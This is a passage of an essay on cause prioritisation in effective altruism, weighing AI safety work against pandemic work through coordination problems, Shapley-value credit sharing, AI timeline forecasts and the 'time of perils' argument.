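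Each of the thirty was right about the margin but wrong to assume that the other 29 would stay where they were. Any one of them could have raised the chance of survival by 0.009 points by staying in AI. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) give a simpler example of the same kind of error in *On the desire to make a difference*. Douglas and Gustav want to have lunch together but can't communicate. Douglas goes for curry because he expects Gustav to, and Gustav goes for pizza because he expects Douglas to, so they miss each other even though each acts sensibly on what he believes.

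The overshoot also depends on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. If returns followed a square-root curve instead, the best split would give pandemics about 41% of the effort, and thirty movers would be almost exactly right.

### Ways to avoid overshooting

The simplest remedy is for people to move one at a time and check the current split before moving. The first twelve would find that they could do more good working on pandemics, and the thirteenth would stay. Stopping a little early loses almost none of the benefit, because the first six movers bring four-fifths of it.

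This works only if the figures are up to date. Suppose ten people move to pandemic work each year, relying on figures that are a year old. In the second year they see 10 units on pandemics when there are already 20, and in the third they see 20 when there are 30. By the time they see that too many have moved, pandemics have 40 units, just as if all thirty had moved at once.

People can shorten the delay by publishing their intentions. With a public list, the thirteenth person would see twelve names and stay in AI. But donors who disagree about the target may have a reason to keep their plans private. GiveWell faced this problem in 2014, when it thought a deworming charity, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, should receive $6 million. A donor who planned to give the charity $1 million thought it should receive up to $8 million. If GiveWell accounted for the gift, it would recommend $1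 million less from other people, and the charity would get $6 million. If the donor said nothing until the end of the giving season, the charity would get $7 million.

A group can also agree on a target split between fields. In the worked example, the target leaves twelve places in pandemic work, which should go to the people best suited to them. If nobody decides who goes, each of the thirty people could move with a probability of 40%. On average, twelve would move, and the expected gain would be about 0.071 points, compared with 0.074 under perfect coordination. They would only need to know the target and the size of the group. Agreeing on the target is harder because it depends on how tractable each field is, which people disagree about.

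Some people won't join any agreement. Under Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, each person therefore first identifies the others who are willing and able to co-operate, then does their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it behaves. If twenty of the thirty are co-operators, only two of them should move if the other ten will move regardless, but twelve should move if the other ten will stay. Someone who followed the rule that would be best if everyone followed it would ignore this difference.

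The economist Roy Harrod had suggested something similar, and the philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed it as either circular or self-contradictory. His objection is understandable, because each person's willingness to co-operate may depend on the other's. Regan argues at length that the idea is logically sound, but he says relatively little about how to practise it. One practical method for funders is to make conditional pledges, which take effect only when the others do, so nobody has to go first. Jaan Tallinn, for example, offered $10 million if others gave the same amount.

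### When too few people move

When a benefit depends on enough people contributing, individual reasoning can lead to the opposite failure, in which too few people try. *Doing Our "Best"?* (Hayward, 2023) describes Henry, a graduate who asks an organisation called Doing the Best We Can how to improve the world. Its advisers agree that political reform would be immensely valuable, but it needs a great many people and too few are likely to take part, so they tell him to earn money and give it to effective charities. Henry then realises that many of his equally able peers have had the same advice. Together they would have had a good chance of winning the reform, and the advice is one reason so few of them tried.

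Henry first blames the organisation, which could have told everyone to go into politics, but then decides that its advice isn't the real problem, because he and his peers could have reached the same conclusion without it. His difficulty is that politics is the best choice if the others choose it too, and otherwise charity is. He can't work out which to expect from concern for the best outcome alone. Hayward concludes that ways of reasoning other than always choosing the best act given what others will do could also lead to the best results.

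The organisation's role does matter for real advisers and large funders, though. An adviser with a hundred followers directs a block of effort, and should compare worlds as in the first table. The adviser should send about 66 of them to AI and 34 to pandemics, even though any one of them who came alone should work on pandemics. If the pandemic field needs twenty more people to build a detection network, as in the earlier example, the adviser should either find all twenty or send nobody to work on it.

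Small groups can often manage without an adviser. Greaves and colleagues describe two friends who both prefer curry but go for pizza because each expects the other to be there. A phone call would fix this, since neither would then have a reason to break the agreement. Twenty people who would all rather build the network than work separately on AI are in the same position.

### Credit that people count twice or not at all

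Individual and group reasoning also conflict when people report their impact. Suppose two funders together pay for the detection network, which would raise the chance of survival by 0.9 points, and neither could have paid for it alone. Because the network needed both funders, each can truthfully claim a counterfactual value of 0.9 points, ignoring what else the money could have done. Their claims add up to 1.8 points, twice what the network achieves.

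If either funder could and would have paid for the whole network alone, removing one of them changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual value of zero even though the 0.9 points are real. Nuño Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented independently at about the same time. Without one of them, the other would still have given the world calculus, so each man's counterfactual value is also zero.

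The counterfactual impacts that people claim can add up to more than the total impact without anyone being mistaken. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog post, gives the example of a debater who wins by two judges' votes to one. The debater and the two judges who voted for them are each counterfactually responsible for the victory. These claims are consistent because a counterfactual value compares two worlds rather than measuring a share of the total.

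These claims can mislead when somebody adds them together or compares them across fields. In another of Sempere's examples, saving a life takes a charity, an evaluator to research it, a philosopher to popularise it and a donor. If each spends $5,000, each can claim to have saved a life for $5,000, but saving another life by repeating all four steps would cost $20,000. In a field where a hundred organisations are all necessary, each of them could make the same claim. The $5,000 figure is still right for a donor who knows that the other three will do their part anyway.

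### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is a share of credit found by averaging an actor's added value over every order in which the actors could have joined. It comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of what groups can achieve by working together. The formula is:

Shapley value of actor i = sum over all groups C without i of [c! × (n − c − 1)! / n!] × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

Here n is the number of actors, c is the number in group C, and v(C) is the value C would produce on its own. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the fraction of possible orders in which the members of C, and no one else, come before i. The second is the value i adds when joining them.

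Two funders can come in only two orders. If both are necessary, the first adds nothing and the second adds 0.9 points, so each funder averages 0.45 across the two orders. If either would be enough, the first adds 0.9 points and the second adds nothing, so each again averages 0.45. The shares add up to 0.9 in both cases.

For a case with three actors, suppose that only a certain health agency can run the network, and that either of two funders, A or B, could pay for it:

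| Order of joining | Agency adds | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, A, B | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Agency, B, A | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A, agency, B | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, agency | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B, agency, A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, agency | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The agency would get 0.9 points by counterfactual value and the funders nothing, because each funder could replace the other. The Shapley value still gives most of the credit to the agency, which nobody could replace, but it gives the funders some. Sempere finds the same pattern in hiring. If one employer has a post that any of three otherwise idle applicants could fill equally well, the employer gets 75% of the credit and each applicant about 8%.

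### Sempere's case for using it

Sempere argues for the Shapley value partly on mathematical grounds. It is the only way of sharing credit in which the shares add up to the total, interchangeable actors get the same share, an actor who never adds anything gets nothing, and an actor's credit for two separate steps is the sum of the credit for each.

He also thinks Shapley values give people better incentives than counterfactual values do. In an example he takes from Rohin Shah, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They could together fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of good, or each fund a $1,000 project worth 10. Each person's counterfactual value is 15 for the large project and 10 for a small one, so people who maximize counterfactual value will choose the large project and produce 15 units instead of 20. Each person's Shapley value is 7.5 for the large project and 10 for a small one, which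 favors the small projects. The loss can be larger with more people. If twenty people are all indispensable to a project worth 100, each has a counterfactual value of 100 for joining it and only 10 for a separate project, but the separate projects are worth 200 in total.

In these cases, people who maximise their counterfactual value can end up with either the better or the worse option, depending on what they expect of each other. If Alice expects Bob to fund a small project, her $1,000 would achieve nothing in the large one, so she should fund a small project too. If she expects him to fund the large one, she should do the same. Both outcomes are stable, so Sempere's claim that such people will choose the worse option is too strong.

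His argument is stronger where credit vanishes. Suppose two funders have 20 units each, and either could complete the detection network. Money that doesn't go to the network goes to AI work. The total gain in survival, in percentage points, is then:

| | B pays for the network | B funds AI work |
|---|---|---|
| A pays for the network | 0.90 | 1.09 |
| A funds AI work | 1.09 | 0.36 |

Each funder would like the other to pay for the network. Funder A should pay unless it thinks B is more than about 79% likely to do so. If each is 90% sure that the other will pay, both fund AI work and nobody builds the network. With Shapley values, each would expect 0.45 points of credit for the network, more than twice the 0.19 points from AI work, so both would choose the network. But if both paid in full, they would waste one payment and gain 0.90 points, instead of the 1.09 they would gain if one of them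 funded AI work. They would still have to agree that only one of them would pay, or that each would pay half and give the rest to AI work.

In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, David Manheim worries about effective altruists who hope to save their own money by having outsiders pay. He objects to the phrase "non-EA money" because outsiders share goals such as preventing pandemics, and he thinks altruists should aim to do the most good in total, whoever gets the credit.

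### Why credit shares do not settle what to do

In response to Sempere's essay, Ord objected that Shapley values can mislead someone when other people have already decided. Suppose Bob has paid his $1,000 towards a large project and can't get it back. Alice can either complete that project, producing 15 units, or fund a small one, producing 10. Her Shapley value for the large project is still only 7.5, so if she goes by Shapley values, she will choose the small project and waste Bob's money.

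Derek Parfit made a similar point in his work on mistakes in moral mathematics, long before effective altruists took up the Shapley value. He argued against the view that each person's contribution is a share of the total benefit. In one case, four people standing on a platform can save a hundred trapped miners, and five people are available. If all five take part, each person's share is twenty lives. But the fifth person could save ten other people alone, and if they join the rescue instead, those ten die and no more miners are saved.

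*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* quotes another case, in which only four people are available to save the hundred, and all four are needed. One of them could leave and save fifty others instead. If the four split the credit equally, each one's share is 25 lives, so leaving looks better, but fifty fewer people would be saved overall. In both cases, Parfit asks which act leads to the most lives saved, even though each of the four then counts as saving all hundred.

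A defender of Shapley values could repair the second case by counting the fifty lives as a contribution this rescuer can make alone. The rescuer's share then rises to 62.5, the other three get 12.5 each, and staying looks better than leaving. But this calculation requires already knowing that the best plan is for all four to stay.

Ord suggested using Shapley values only when other people's decisions are still "live". Manheim agreed, and argued that they usually are, because large funders make commitments year after year and respond to one another. A funder that thinks it is moving last this year will still affect what others do next year. If a funder always treats others' choices as fixed, the others also have a reason to commit early to their favourite projects and leave someone else to complete them.

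Even when all the decisions are still open, Shapley values can lead to bad choices. If all thirty people in the worked example move, the total change is −0.021 points, so each person's share is slightly negative and, by this rule, all thirty should stay. If only twenty are considering a move, each share is positive and all twenty should go. In both cases, the best number to move is twelve. Equal actors get equal shares, so under this rule they should all do the same thing, while the best plan needs some to go and others to stay.

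In Manheim's example, three teams each have an independent 50% chance of developing a vaccine. Given that the other two are trying, each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. Those chances add up to 37.5%, although the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. If a success is worth three times the cost of one programme, each team would conclude it should drop out. Manheim considers this a flaw in counterfactual reasoning, and he is right that three teams who all reasoned this way would produce no vaccine. But the Shapley value doesn't help, because each team's share of the chance of success is 29%, which is worth 0.875 of a programme's cost. All three would still drop out, even though the best plan is for exactly one team to try.

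The error can also go the other way. In the comments under the post, Vasco Grilo and another reader worked through a case where each programme costs 2 and a success is worth 8. The expected net value is 2 with one team or with two, but only 1 with three. Each team's Shapley value is positive, at one-third, so all three would join. Grilo replied that teams would compare their share with other uses of the money. That comparison would help only if some teams had a better alternative and others didn't.

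Another commenter made the most general objection, that a group's Shapley values always add up to the value of what the group does together, so a group that wants the best total can compare totals directly without calculating the shares. Manheim accepted that the Shapley value was the wrong tool for these decisions, but not that "model counterfactuals better" was an adequate answer, because it leaves open how people should co-operate.

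Counterfactual value is the right guide for someone who has a fair idea of what others will do and can't influence it. Most small donors and most people choosing a job are in this position. When a group's choices are still open and its members can talk, they should compare complete plans. Once they have chosen a plan, the Shapley value is useful for dividing the cost, rewarding contributors or judging a track record. Two funders who are both necessary to the network could reasonably pay 10 units each.

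Even for those purposes, the result depends on who counts as one actor. Sempere imagines an Indian state that spends $60 million to vaccinate three million people, and a charity that spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in another 500,000. If we count the government as one actor, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If we count the same government as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, at $2.20 each.

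### The wish to make a difference oneself

Much of the trouble with credit comes from wanting one's own contribution to be large. Greaves and colleagues contrast this wish with benevolence, which in its purest form means preferring one option to another exactly when it is better. They give the example of Jon, who can join the rescue after a landslide. If the disaster is mild, he will save two people and one will still die. If it is severe, he will save six and fourteen will still die. Jon hopes it is severe because he would save more people himself. Alice and Bob would make the same mistake if they preferred the large project because each could then claim 15 units instead of 10.

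Jon's preference is harmless, because he can't choose how bad the landslide is. A preference like his does more harm when people are also averse to risk in the difference they personally make. Greaves and colleagues give the example of two donors, Rio and Renzo, who can each choose a safe project or a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but does some harm, which we can count as half a life lost. A risky project saves either four lives or none, and exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed.

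A donor who wants to be sure of achieving something may prefer saving 1.5 lives for certain to an even chance of saving four or none. If two donors face this choice and exactly one of their gambles would succeed, they save the equivalent of three lives by both playing safe, but would be certain to save four by both taking the risk. Two funders could make the same mistake with rival tests for deception in AI systems if they knew that exactly one test would work. If each funded a different test, each would have an even chance of paying for nothing, but together they would be certain to fund the one that works.

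Aversion to unknown odds can have the same effect. In a variant, two donors choose between an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and one with an unknown mixture of the two colors, where a win saves slightly more lives. One donor wins on black and the other on red. If a single ball settles both bets, exactly one donor will win whichever urn they choose, so they should choose the unknown mixture, where the win saves more lives. But a donor who dislikes not knowing their own odds of winning will choose the 50-50 urn.

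Greaves and colleagues conclude that preferences like Rio's and Renzo's can't be purely benevolent, but they don't claim that wanting to make a difference oneself is always wrong. They also prove that a group can avoid this kind of loss if its members share the same probabilities and the same measure of value, and maximise expected value. Nobody can improve on the combination of choices with the highest expected value by changing only their own choice, so everyone has reason to do their part if they expect the others to. In the worked example, twelve people move in that combination. The proof shows that such a combination exists, but people still have to find it and trust one another to follow it.

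The proof fails when people disagree about the probabilities, as funders of work on existential risk often do. Suppose two funders have one unit each, and both think a unit of AI work is worth 2. The first thinks a unit of pandemic work is worth 3 and a unit of nuclear work is worth nothing, and the second thinks the reverse. Each will judge the total to be worth 3 if they fund their favourites, but 4 if they agree to put both units into AI.

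## How the timing of each danger changes the answer

The worked example uses Ord's figures for a whole century, a 10% risk from AI and a 3% risk from engineered pandemics. The newcomer treated them as totals and didn't ask when each danger might arise. The timing could matter a great deal if transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, arrives early in the century.

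### Counting only the years before transformative AI

If transformative AI is aligned, meaning that it does what people want, it might deal with the other dangers, for example by designing a vaccine for any new pathogen within days. If it is misaligned and causes an existential catastrophe, it no longer matters whether anyone prevented a pandemic. On this argument, pandemic work is useful only against pandemics that would come before transformative AI.

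To see how much this removes, we can turn the 3% risk per century into a yearly risk. If the yearly risk h is constant, then (1 − h)^100 = 0.97, which makes h about 0.03%. The risk over n years is 1 − 0.97^(n/100). As before, one unit of pandemic work cuts that risk by 1% of its size, and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving AI:

| Years until transformative AI | Pandemic risk in those years | Gain in survival from one unit of pandemic work | Better choice for the next unit |
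|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15% | 0.0014 points | AI, by a factor of 8 |
| 25 | 0.76% | 0.007 points | AI, by a factor of 1.6 |
| 40 | 1.2% | 0.011 points | About equal |
| 100 | 3% | 0.027 points | Pandemics, by a factor of 2.5 |

The newcomer should therefore switch to AI if the window is shorter than about 40 years. The table overstates the value of pandemic work, because it assumes each unit lowers the risk from the first day. A detection network that took three years to build would miss 60% of a five-year window but only 12% of a 25-year one.

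Nearly all of this effect comes from the claim about aligned AI. The risk from misaligned AI is already included in the 90% chance of surviving AI, and by Ord's estimates it reduces the value of pandemic work by only a tenth.

### How far the forecasts disagree

Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, collects forecasts from people who follow AI closely. Their dates are up to two decades apart, and each is for a different milestone:

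| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic (in early 2025) | AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | Median 2032 |
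| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

Amodei and Erdil may therefore disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the notes to Ord's interview with Wiblin, lists this among the common errors in the debate. The pandemic worker needs the date when AI ends the risk from pandemics, which is not one of the five milestones. That date could come years after AI can do all remote work, because somebody still has to make and distribute the vaccines.

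Forecasts have also moved quickly. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reported that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave even odds of artificial general intelligence by 2041, and that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had just moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. According to Ord, the average Metaculus forecast went from about 50 years away to about 5 over one five-year period. Individual forecasters are also very unsure. Kokotajlo gives an 80% chance that his milestone falls between 2027 and some time after 2050, and Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

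Ord concludes that people should plan for the whole range instead of choosing a year. This matters for the newcomer because pandemic risk builds up almost in proportion to time, so its expected size depends on the average window, and a few very long windows pull the average well above the median. With an invented spread that roughly resembles Ord's, giving a 10% chance of 3 years, 40% of 8 years, 40% of 30 years and 10% of 100 years, the expected pandemic risk before transformative AI is 0.77%, about the same as in a fixed 25-year window. A newcomer who used Ord's median of 12 years would get 0.36% and undervalue pandemic work by half. AI would still be the better choice, but only by a factor of 1.6.

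### Whether aligned AI would end the other risks

All of this assumes that aligned AI ends pandemic risk. In the cases where it doesn't, the full century's pandemic risk counts again. With a five-year window, the newcomer should still choose pandemics unless the chance that aligned AI ends pandemic risk is above about 63%. With a 25-year window, the threshold is 79%.

Researchers at Rethink Priorities, an organisation that compares ways of doing good, published a reply in 2025 to the claim that AI makes other work pointless. They expect the transition to be more like a series of changes, spread over years and arriving in different places at different times, than a single event. Once a solution has been invented, people still have to make it reliable, find the energy and hardware for it, and fit it into existing systems. If transformative AI arrived in five years but took another twenty to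 make us safe from pandemics, the relevant period would be 25 years rather than five, with five times as much risk.

They also think that more intelligence won't remove some obstacles. One of their examples is HIV, for which scientists have developed excellent treatments, but political changes in the United States have removed much of the money and infrastructure that got them to patients. Pandemic prevention also depends on politics, since governments must require laboratories to screen DNA orders and must pay for stockpiles that may never be used. Rethink Priorities adds that when people are working against each other, AI helps both sides. No industry will use AI to make malaria more resistant to drugs, but someone trying to turn a pathogen into a weapon could use AI as readily as the people trying to stop them.

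These points support a longer window better than they support one that never closes. One reader objected that very capable AI might cut the time needed to build factories to a couple of years. One of the writers agreed that capacity was a weak point in their case, and said that social and legal barriers mattered more. A new technology can also change less than people expect. The reply cites Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1951 that the century would probably end in human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and older tools such as diplomacy and conventional forces still mattered in the nuclear age. But this is one failed prediction, and AI could be different.

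Rethink Priorities also applies the argument to AI work. If future AI will do other research better than people can, it will do safety research better too. If it will change politics and law so much that today's plans become useless, that includes today's plans for AI policy. This is a good objection to AI projects that would mature after the transition. It is weaker against work that helps decide how the transition goes, because people can't leave that work to an aligned system they don't yet have. The same timing favours some biosecurity projects, since disease surveillance and international agreements could help governments handle an emergency caused by AI.

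A commenter on the reply thought it had addressed the wrong claim. In his view, the main case for AI work is that AI matters much more than everything else, even if other work is still useful. Another commenter proposed a milder version of the claim, in which transformative AI removes 50% to 90% of the value of other work. In the worked example, the newcomer should switch to AI once pandemic work loses more than about 60% of its value, so a loss in that range could favor either field.

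### When AI raises another risk first

The years just before transformative AI may be unusually dangerous, although assuming a constant yearly risk simplifies the arithmetic. Rethink Priorities' 2023 report *Charting the precipice* raises the possibility that, before aligned AI exists, tools for making biological weapons will improve faster than defences against them. Pandemic risk could then be highest in that period.

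The table of windows shows how much the yearly pandemic risk would have to rise for pandemic work to do as much good as AI work. In a five-year window, pandemic work is worth an eighth as much, so the yearly risk would have to be about eight times as high. In a 25-year window, a rise of 60% would be enough. If the yearly risk were ten times as high for the next five years, the risk over those years alone would be 1.5%, and the newcomer would again do slightly more good in pandemics.

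Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts rough numbers on the danger. Two of its researchers separately guessed the chance that humanity gets through the next century without a catastrophe such as war or an engineered pandemic, given that AI doesn't take over and that a tiny group doesn't seize control. They made a guess for each of three dates at which AI might fully automate AI research:

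| AI research fully automated by | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 97% | 98.5% |
| 2035 | 96% | 97% |
| 2045 | 95% | 95.5% |

Moving the date when AI research is automated from 2027 to 2045 adds 2 or 3 percentage points of risk over 18 years, or 0.11 to 0.17 points a year. That is roughly four to five times the 0.03% in the worked example, but the comparison is loose because these guesses include war, as well as disasters that humanity would survive in a damaged state. The researchers describe their numbers as illegible guesses. They put the risk at 1.5% to 3% if AI research is automated by 2027, far more than two ordinary years would contribute, so they evidently don't expect other dangers to disappear as soon as that happens.

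A rising risk can also change which projects are best. Most would-be attackers currently lack the knowledge to make a biological weapon, and this is the main thing stopping them, so making the ingredients harder to buy helps only somewhat. One of the writers of the 2025 reply pointed out that controlling the ingredients would become much more useful if AI supplied that knowledge. AI could also improve defences and lower the yearly risk. Forethought expects both effects and is unsure how they balance, which is a reason to estimate the risk for particular periods instead of dividing a century's total by a hundred.

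### What short timelines do to AI safety work

An early date leaves AI safety projects less time to mature, but it also means fewer people will have worked on the problem by the deadline, which makes each person's work more valuable. Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model captures the second effect because it counts all the effort up to the deadline.

Suppose the worked example's 90 units on AI are one year's effort, and effort grows by 25% a year, close to the recent growth in AI safety staff. The field would put in about 740 units over five years and about 9,900 over fifteen. One unit of work today would then do 13 times as much good if the deadline were five years away as if it were fifteen.

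Suppose the two deadlines are equally likely, and the newcomer can either do one unit of direct work now or start a project that takes eight years to produce anything. The slow project is useless if the deadline comes early, which by itself would halve its expected value. Each unit of work also matters more if the deadline is early, so the project would have to produce about 14 units to match one unit now. With growth of 10% a year, the figure is about 6. It would also be lower if returns diminished more slowly than a logarithmic curve implies.

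Ord is more favourable to slow projects. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time. But he also says that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. The arithmetic above suggests it could matter much more if the field keeps growing at its recent rate.

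A slow project can still have a large enough payoff to justify it. In 2009, Ord and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income and now has more than 10,000 members. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and helps when society is least prepared, but he rejected the blanket advice to choose only projects that pay off quickly.

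Workers and donors may also need to plan for different dates. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policy specialists have the most influence over the risk of an AI takeover if transformative AI comes within a few years. Donors may have more influence if it comes nearer to 2035, because a field can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. With more time, funders could build up organisations gradually and might be able to pay for safety research by AI systems that people can still control. The calculation above treats every unit of effort as equally easy to use, so it overstates how much an early date helps a donor.

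### When labour on a risk is worth most

The best time to do a piece of work also depends on the kind of work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord describes one effect that favours waiting and several that favour starting early.

The effect that favours waiting is what Ord calls nearsightedness. People see distant dangers poorly, so someone who tackles a danger decades in advance may choose the wrong problem or approach, or do work that others would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specialised research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

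Other kinds of work gain from an early start. If a movement is training the wrong specialists, correcting this early saves more wasted effort than correcting it late. A person who learns a skill early, or an organisation that fixes its management early, has longer to use the improvement. Recruitment can compound, and Ord suggested that an early hour spent building a movement might bring in a hundred hours of later work. Some research has to happen in stages because each result is needed for the next, so adding more people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this effect, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of only a couple of years.

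In 2014, Ord advised spending the next decade mainly on finding the right direction, building skills and attracting people, and doing more of the specialised research after that. He added that early research could still be worthwhile if it showed whether a risk was real or made the subject academically credible enough to attract others. At the time, surveys of experts put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. That decade is now over, and Ord's median estimate for transformative AI is only 12 years away. The difficulty of foreseeing which research will be useful is therefore a weaker reason to postpone AI safety research than it was, and there is less time for new recruits to attract others.

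A pandemic could begin in any year, so a detection network protects people from the day it is ready, and finishing it ten years late loses ten years of protection. A solution to the alignment problem only has to be ready before the first system that needs it, so a ten-year delay makes the solution useless only if that system arrives first. The loss from a newcomer's years of training is therefore predictable in pandemic work, while in AI it depends mostly on when transformative AI arrives.

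### The time of perils

How much humanity gains by surviving this century also depends on what happens afterward. The "time of perils" hypothesis, named by the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. If the hypothesis is false, work on existential risk may be worth far less than its supporters believe, according to the philosopher David Thorstad.

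Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a model that Ord devised. Every century has the same value v and the same existential risk r, for ever. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1/r centuries in total, including this one, so survival is worth v/r. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r. Its value is:

f × r × (v/r) = f × v

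The risk r cancels, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Removing it altogether would be worth only one century. When the risk is higher, there is more to prevent, but humanity is also more likely to be lost to a later catastrophe if it survives this century.

The time of perils changes this. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then drops, and let V be the value of the safe future that follows. Thorstad's formula for the same action becomes:

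value = f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V

The first part is never more than one century's worth. The second can be enormous, but only if the dangerous period is short and the risk after it is very low. With a 20% risk per century during the perils, a 10% proportional reduction in this century's risk is worth this many centuries of human life:

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
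|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to put a lot of effort into surviving it. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time left.

He considers three reasons to expect that risk will fall, and finds none of them convincing. Humanity might become wiser, but he sees no mechanism strong enough to bring the risk down. Even a perfectly united world would care at most about twenty times as much about the risk as a country with 5% of the world's population does now. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but in the economic model behind that idea, existential risk comes from consumption, while most of the danger seems to come from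 new technology. Settlements in space would protect against asteroids, but less obviously against a hostile AI or an engineered pathogen.

In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils. This is a large omission, since many people who work on AI risk expect AI to do so. Rethink Priorities breaks their view into 18 premises, including that aligned AI would be able to solve the other risks and keep them solved, and thinks it reasonable to give the whole set a low probability, perhaps below 1%. That estimate deserves little weight, because Rethink Priorities doesn't defend a probability for any single premise and accepts that the argument may not need all 18. Several premises would also tend to be true together, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would understate the chance that all of them are true.

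A companion paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023), applies the same reasoning to a published estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut biological risk by 1% in relative terms. One version of the estimate put the cost at $18 to $50 for each future year of life saved, but it left out other ways humanity might die out. With a total existential risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme lowers biological risk in this century alone, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000.

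### When later risk changes the ranking

Figures like these could persuade a donor to give to global health instead. They don't help much in choosing between existential risks, because every risk gets the same multiplier. In the worked example, one unit of pandemic work adds 0.027 percentage points to the chance of surviving this century and one unit of AI work adds 0.011. To value them, we multiply both by what survival is worth:

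| Risk in later centuries | Value of surviving this century | One unit of pandemic work | One unit of AI work | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 12.7% a century | 7.9 v | 0.0021 v | 0.0008 v | 2.5 |
| Falls to 0.1% a century | 1,000 v | 0.27 v | 0.11 v | 2.5 |

The stakes differ by a factor of more than a hundred, but the newcomer's choice is the same. (This leaves out any effect of AI on the window for pandemics.)

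The ranking can change if one kind of work also lowers risk in later centuries. Suppose the total risk would otherwise stay at 12.7% a century, and a unit of AI work cuts it by the same amount in each of the next three centuries, while a unit of pandemic work cuts it only in this one. The AI unit is then worth slightly more. If its effect lasted forever, it would be worth about three times as much as the pandemic unit. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, which compares 20 scenarios for future risk and growth, also finds that the value of a reduction depends heavily on how long it lasts. It notes that it may be implausible for a reduction to last long enough to be enormously valuable.

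Work that helps to end the time of perils could matter even more. Suppose that if humanity survives this century, there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% a century for good, and otherwise it stays at 12.7%. Surviving is then worth about 107 centuries. One unit of AI work would only have to raise the 10% chance to 10.002% to match a unit of pandemic work. We can't easily tell whether a year of one person's work has even that small an effect, but the possibility could outweigh everything else in the comparison. A lasting international system for controlling dangerous technology might also end the time of perils, so the same reasoning could apply to work outside AI.

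If aligned AI will end the time of perils, surviving this century is much more valuable, which strengthens the case for pandemic work and AI work equally. But pandemics then matter only until that AI arrives, which favours AI work. Someone who uses the safe future to argue for preventing pandemics therefore can't consistently count a hundred years of pandemic risk.

The danger might also return. Rethink Priorities proposes a more general hypothesis in which humanity faces several periods of high risk, which it calls great filters. The time of perils is the special case with only one such period. If aligned AI gets humanity through the first period but not the rest, institutions that can deal with unforeseen dangers would be worth more than work that addresses only the first.

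## What published comparisons of AI safety with other risks found

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues have twice compared AI safety with work on other risks. In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021), they compared it with preparing for a worldwide loss of electricity and industry, and in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022), with developing foods that need little or no sunlight. They chose AI safety as the benchmark because people who work on existential risk generally give it the highest priority. Both times, they concluded that the next dollar would very probably do more good if it went to the alternative.

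### What the money would buy

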